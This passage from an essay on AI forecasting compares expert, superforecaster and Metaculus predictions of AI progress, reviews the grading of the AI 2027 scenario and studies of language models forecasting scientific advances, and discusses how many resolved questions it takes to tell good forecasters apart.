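The same set of questions included the time horizon at 80% success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, equivalent to doubling every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the expected growth had already occurred.

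Experts' longer-term forecast looks stranger. Their median date for an eight-hour time horizon was 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. To go from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030, the time horizon would need to double only once every two and a half to three years. Experts seem to have extended the trend for a few months and then assumed a sharp slowdown. They may be right if computing budgets stop growing, but so far assuming a slowdown has made their AI forecasts too late.

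The panel is still more optimistic about AI than most people. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of LEAP's questions. The experts expect much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Anthropic's poll on Nobel-level discoveries suggests that many staff at these companies share their leaders' optimism.

### Metaculus and the grading of AI 2027

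On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can make a prediction and update it at any time. In July 2026, the site's forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. These dates had moved later since 2025, even though AI made rapid progress over that year. The forecasters may have been too optimistic in 2025. The definition may also explain the shift, because the stricter question requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, and getting better at mathematics doesn't bring AI much closer to that.

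*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and then improve very quickly. The project later graded the scenario and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised that figure to about 75%. If the pace stays constant, an event that the scenario places 24 months after publication would take 37 months at 65% and 32 months at 75%.

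That is a small error for such an ambitious forecast, and the project graded itself more harshly than Kurzweil graded himself. But the grade mostly covers the scenario's early stages, when AI had only begun to help with research. The dramatic later stages depend on AI speeding up its own development. A slightly slower start could delay that feedback by a few months, or the feedback might never be strong enough to produce those stages, and the early results are consistent with both possibilities.

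The project also runs a yearly forecasting survey. In 2025, its participants were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

| Who was asked | When | What must happen | Median date |
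|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the AI Futures survey | 2025 | AI does every cognitive task better than people | 2030 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | 2032 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
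| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | Same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Definitions can't explain the whole spread, because AI Impacts' milestone includes physical tasks, which should make it harder to reach than LEAP's, yet its date is earlier. Part of the difference probably comes from who takes part, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to answer an AI forecasting survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also finds a divide between methods. The central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, while the estimate from the large survey of researchers cited in the review is 2047.

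### Can AI forecast science?

If people are poor at predicting discoveries, AI systems might do better, since their training covers far more of the literature than a person can read. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The models had to predict whether an advance would happen by a certain date, choose its mechanism from four options, propose a method and estimate when the advance would appear.

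In one advance, researchers found that certain compounds strengthen pain relief from opioids in mice without worsening the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted that this would not happen by December 2025, the month it happened. It then answered yes to a false, altered version of the claim, and predicted that the real finding would come in November 2029.

| Task | Result for events after each model's training data ended | Guessing |
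|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 45–53% correct | 50% |
| Which mechanism? | 43–79% correct | 25% |
| Propose a method | 3.3–5.0 out of 10 | not applicable |
| When will it appear? | 5–36 months too late on average | not applicable |

The models were good at recognising a plausible mechanism but could not usefully predict whether an advance would happen. Weak forecasting may be only part of the reason. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time about events after its training data ended and only 50% of the time about earlier ones, so it had trouble even with findings that were already published. The questions are also extremely specific, and "no" is a sensible answer to almost any precise claim about what scientists will find by a given date.

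The lateness may partly come from how Wu and colleagues chose the advances. Suppose discoveries are spread evenly from 2024 through 2029, and a forecaster predicts January 2027 for each. The forecasts are right on average, but they look almost two years too late if someone checks only the discoveries made by March 2026. Still, giving the models relevant earlier research improved their answers without removing the errors. None of the six models is as capable as the systems behind the mathematical results of September 2026.

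*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small language models on pairs of research ideas, along with the benchmark results each idea led to. After training, they picked the more successful idea more often than much larger models did.

In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) predict which research concepts scientists will start to connect. Given one pair of concepts that later became linked and one that didn't, their model ranks the linked pair higher about 96% of the time. But links are rare, so a model that ranks pairs this well can still be wrong about most of the pairs it flags. Suppose 1,000 out of a million pairs become linked, and a model finds 900 of them but also flags a tenth of the pairs that don't. Fewer than 1% of the pairs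 it flags would become linked. Predicting a new link between two concepts also falls far short of predicting a breakthrough.

### Why a good record may not carry over

Showing that one forecaster is better than another takes many resolved questions. Suppose a type of event happens 10% of the time, and one person always says 10% while another always says 20%. On average, their Brier scores differ by only 0.01, while luck moves the difference on a single question by about 0.06. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 140 independent questions. In FRI's tournament, 38 questions have resolved, on several unrelated subjects.

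The four AI questions are not independent either. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all four results, so someone who foresaw this would have done well on every question.

Forecasts about benchmarks are also easier to score, because the questions resolve quickly and by a fixed rule. A test has an answer key, and a new model's result arrives within days of its release. It may take ten years to establish whether a biological discovery was important, and experts may still disagree. Most of the questions that forecasters can practise on are therefore about the kinds of tasks at which AI improves fastest. Someone who learns from them to expect rapid progress could be badly wrong about medicine, where trials take years.

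In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views about risks up to 2100. The most accurate people disagreed about the long term as much as everyone else, so we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

When no measurement exists, forecasters can predict a judgement instead. LEAP's participants, for example, forecast whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Such questions are harder to interpret because a panellist might expect AGI to exist but also expect the others to refuse to call it that. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch report on LEAP after critics pointed out that it had misdescribed a question of this type, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A similar question in the 2022 tournament is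 whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.
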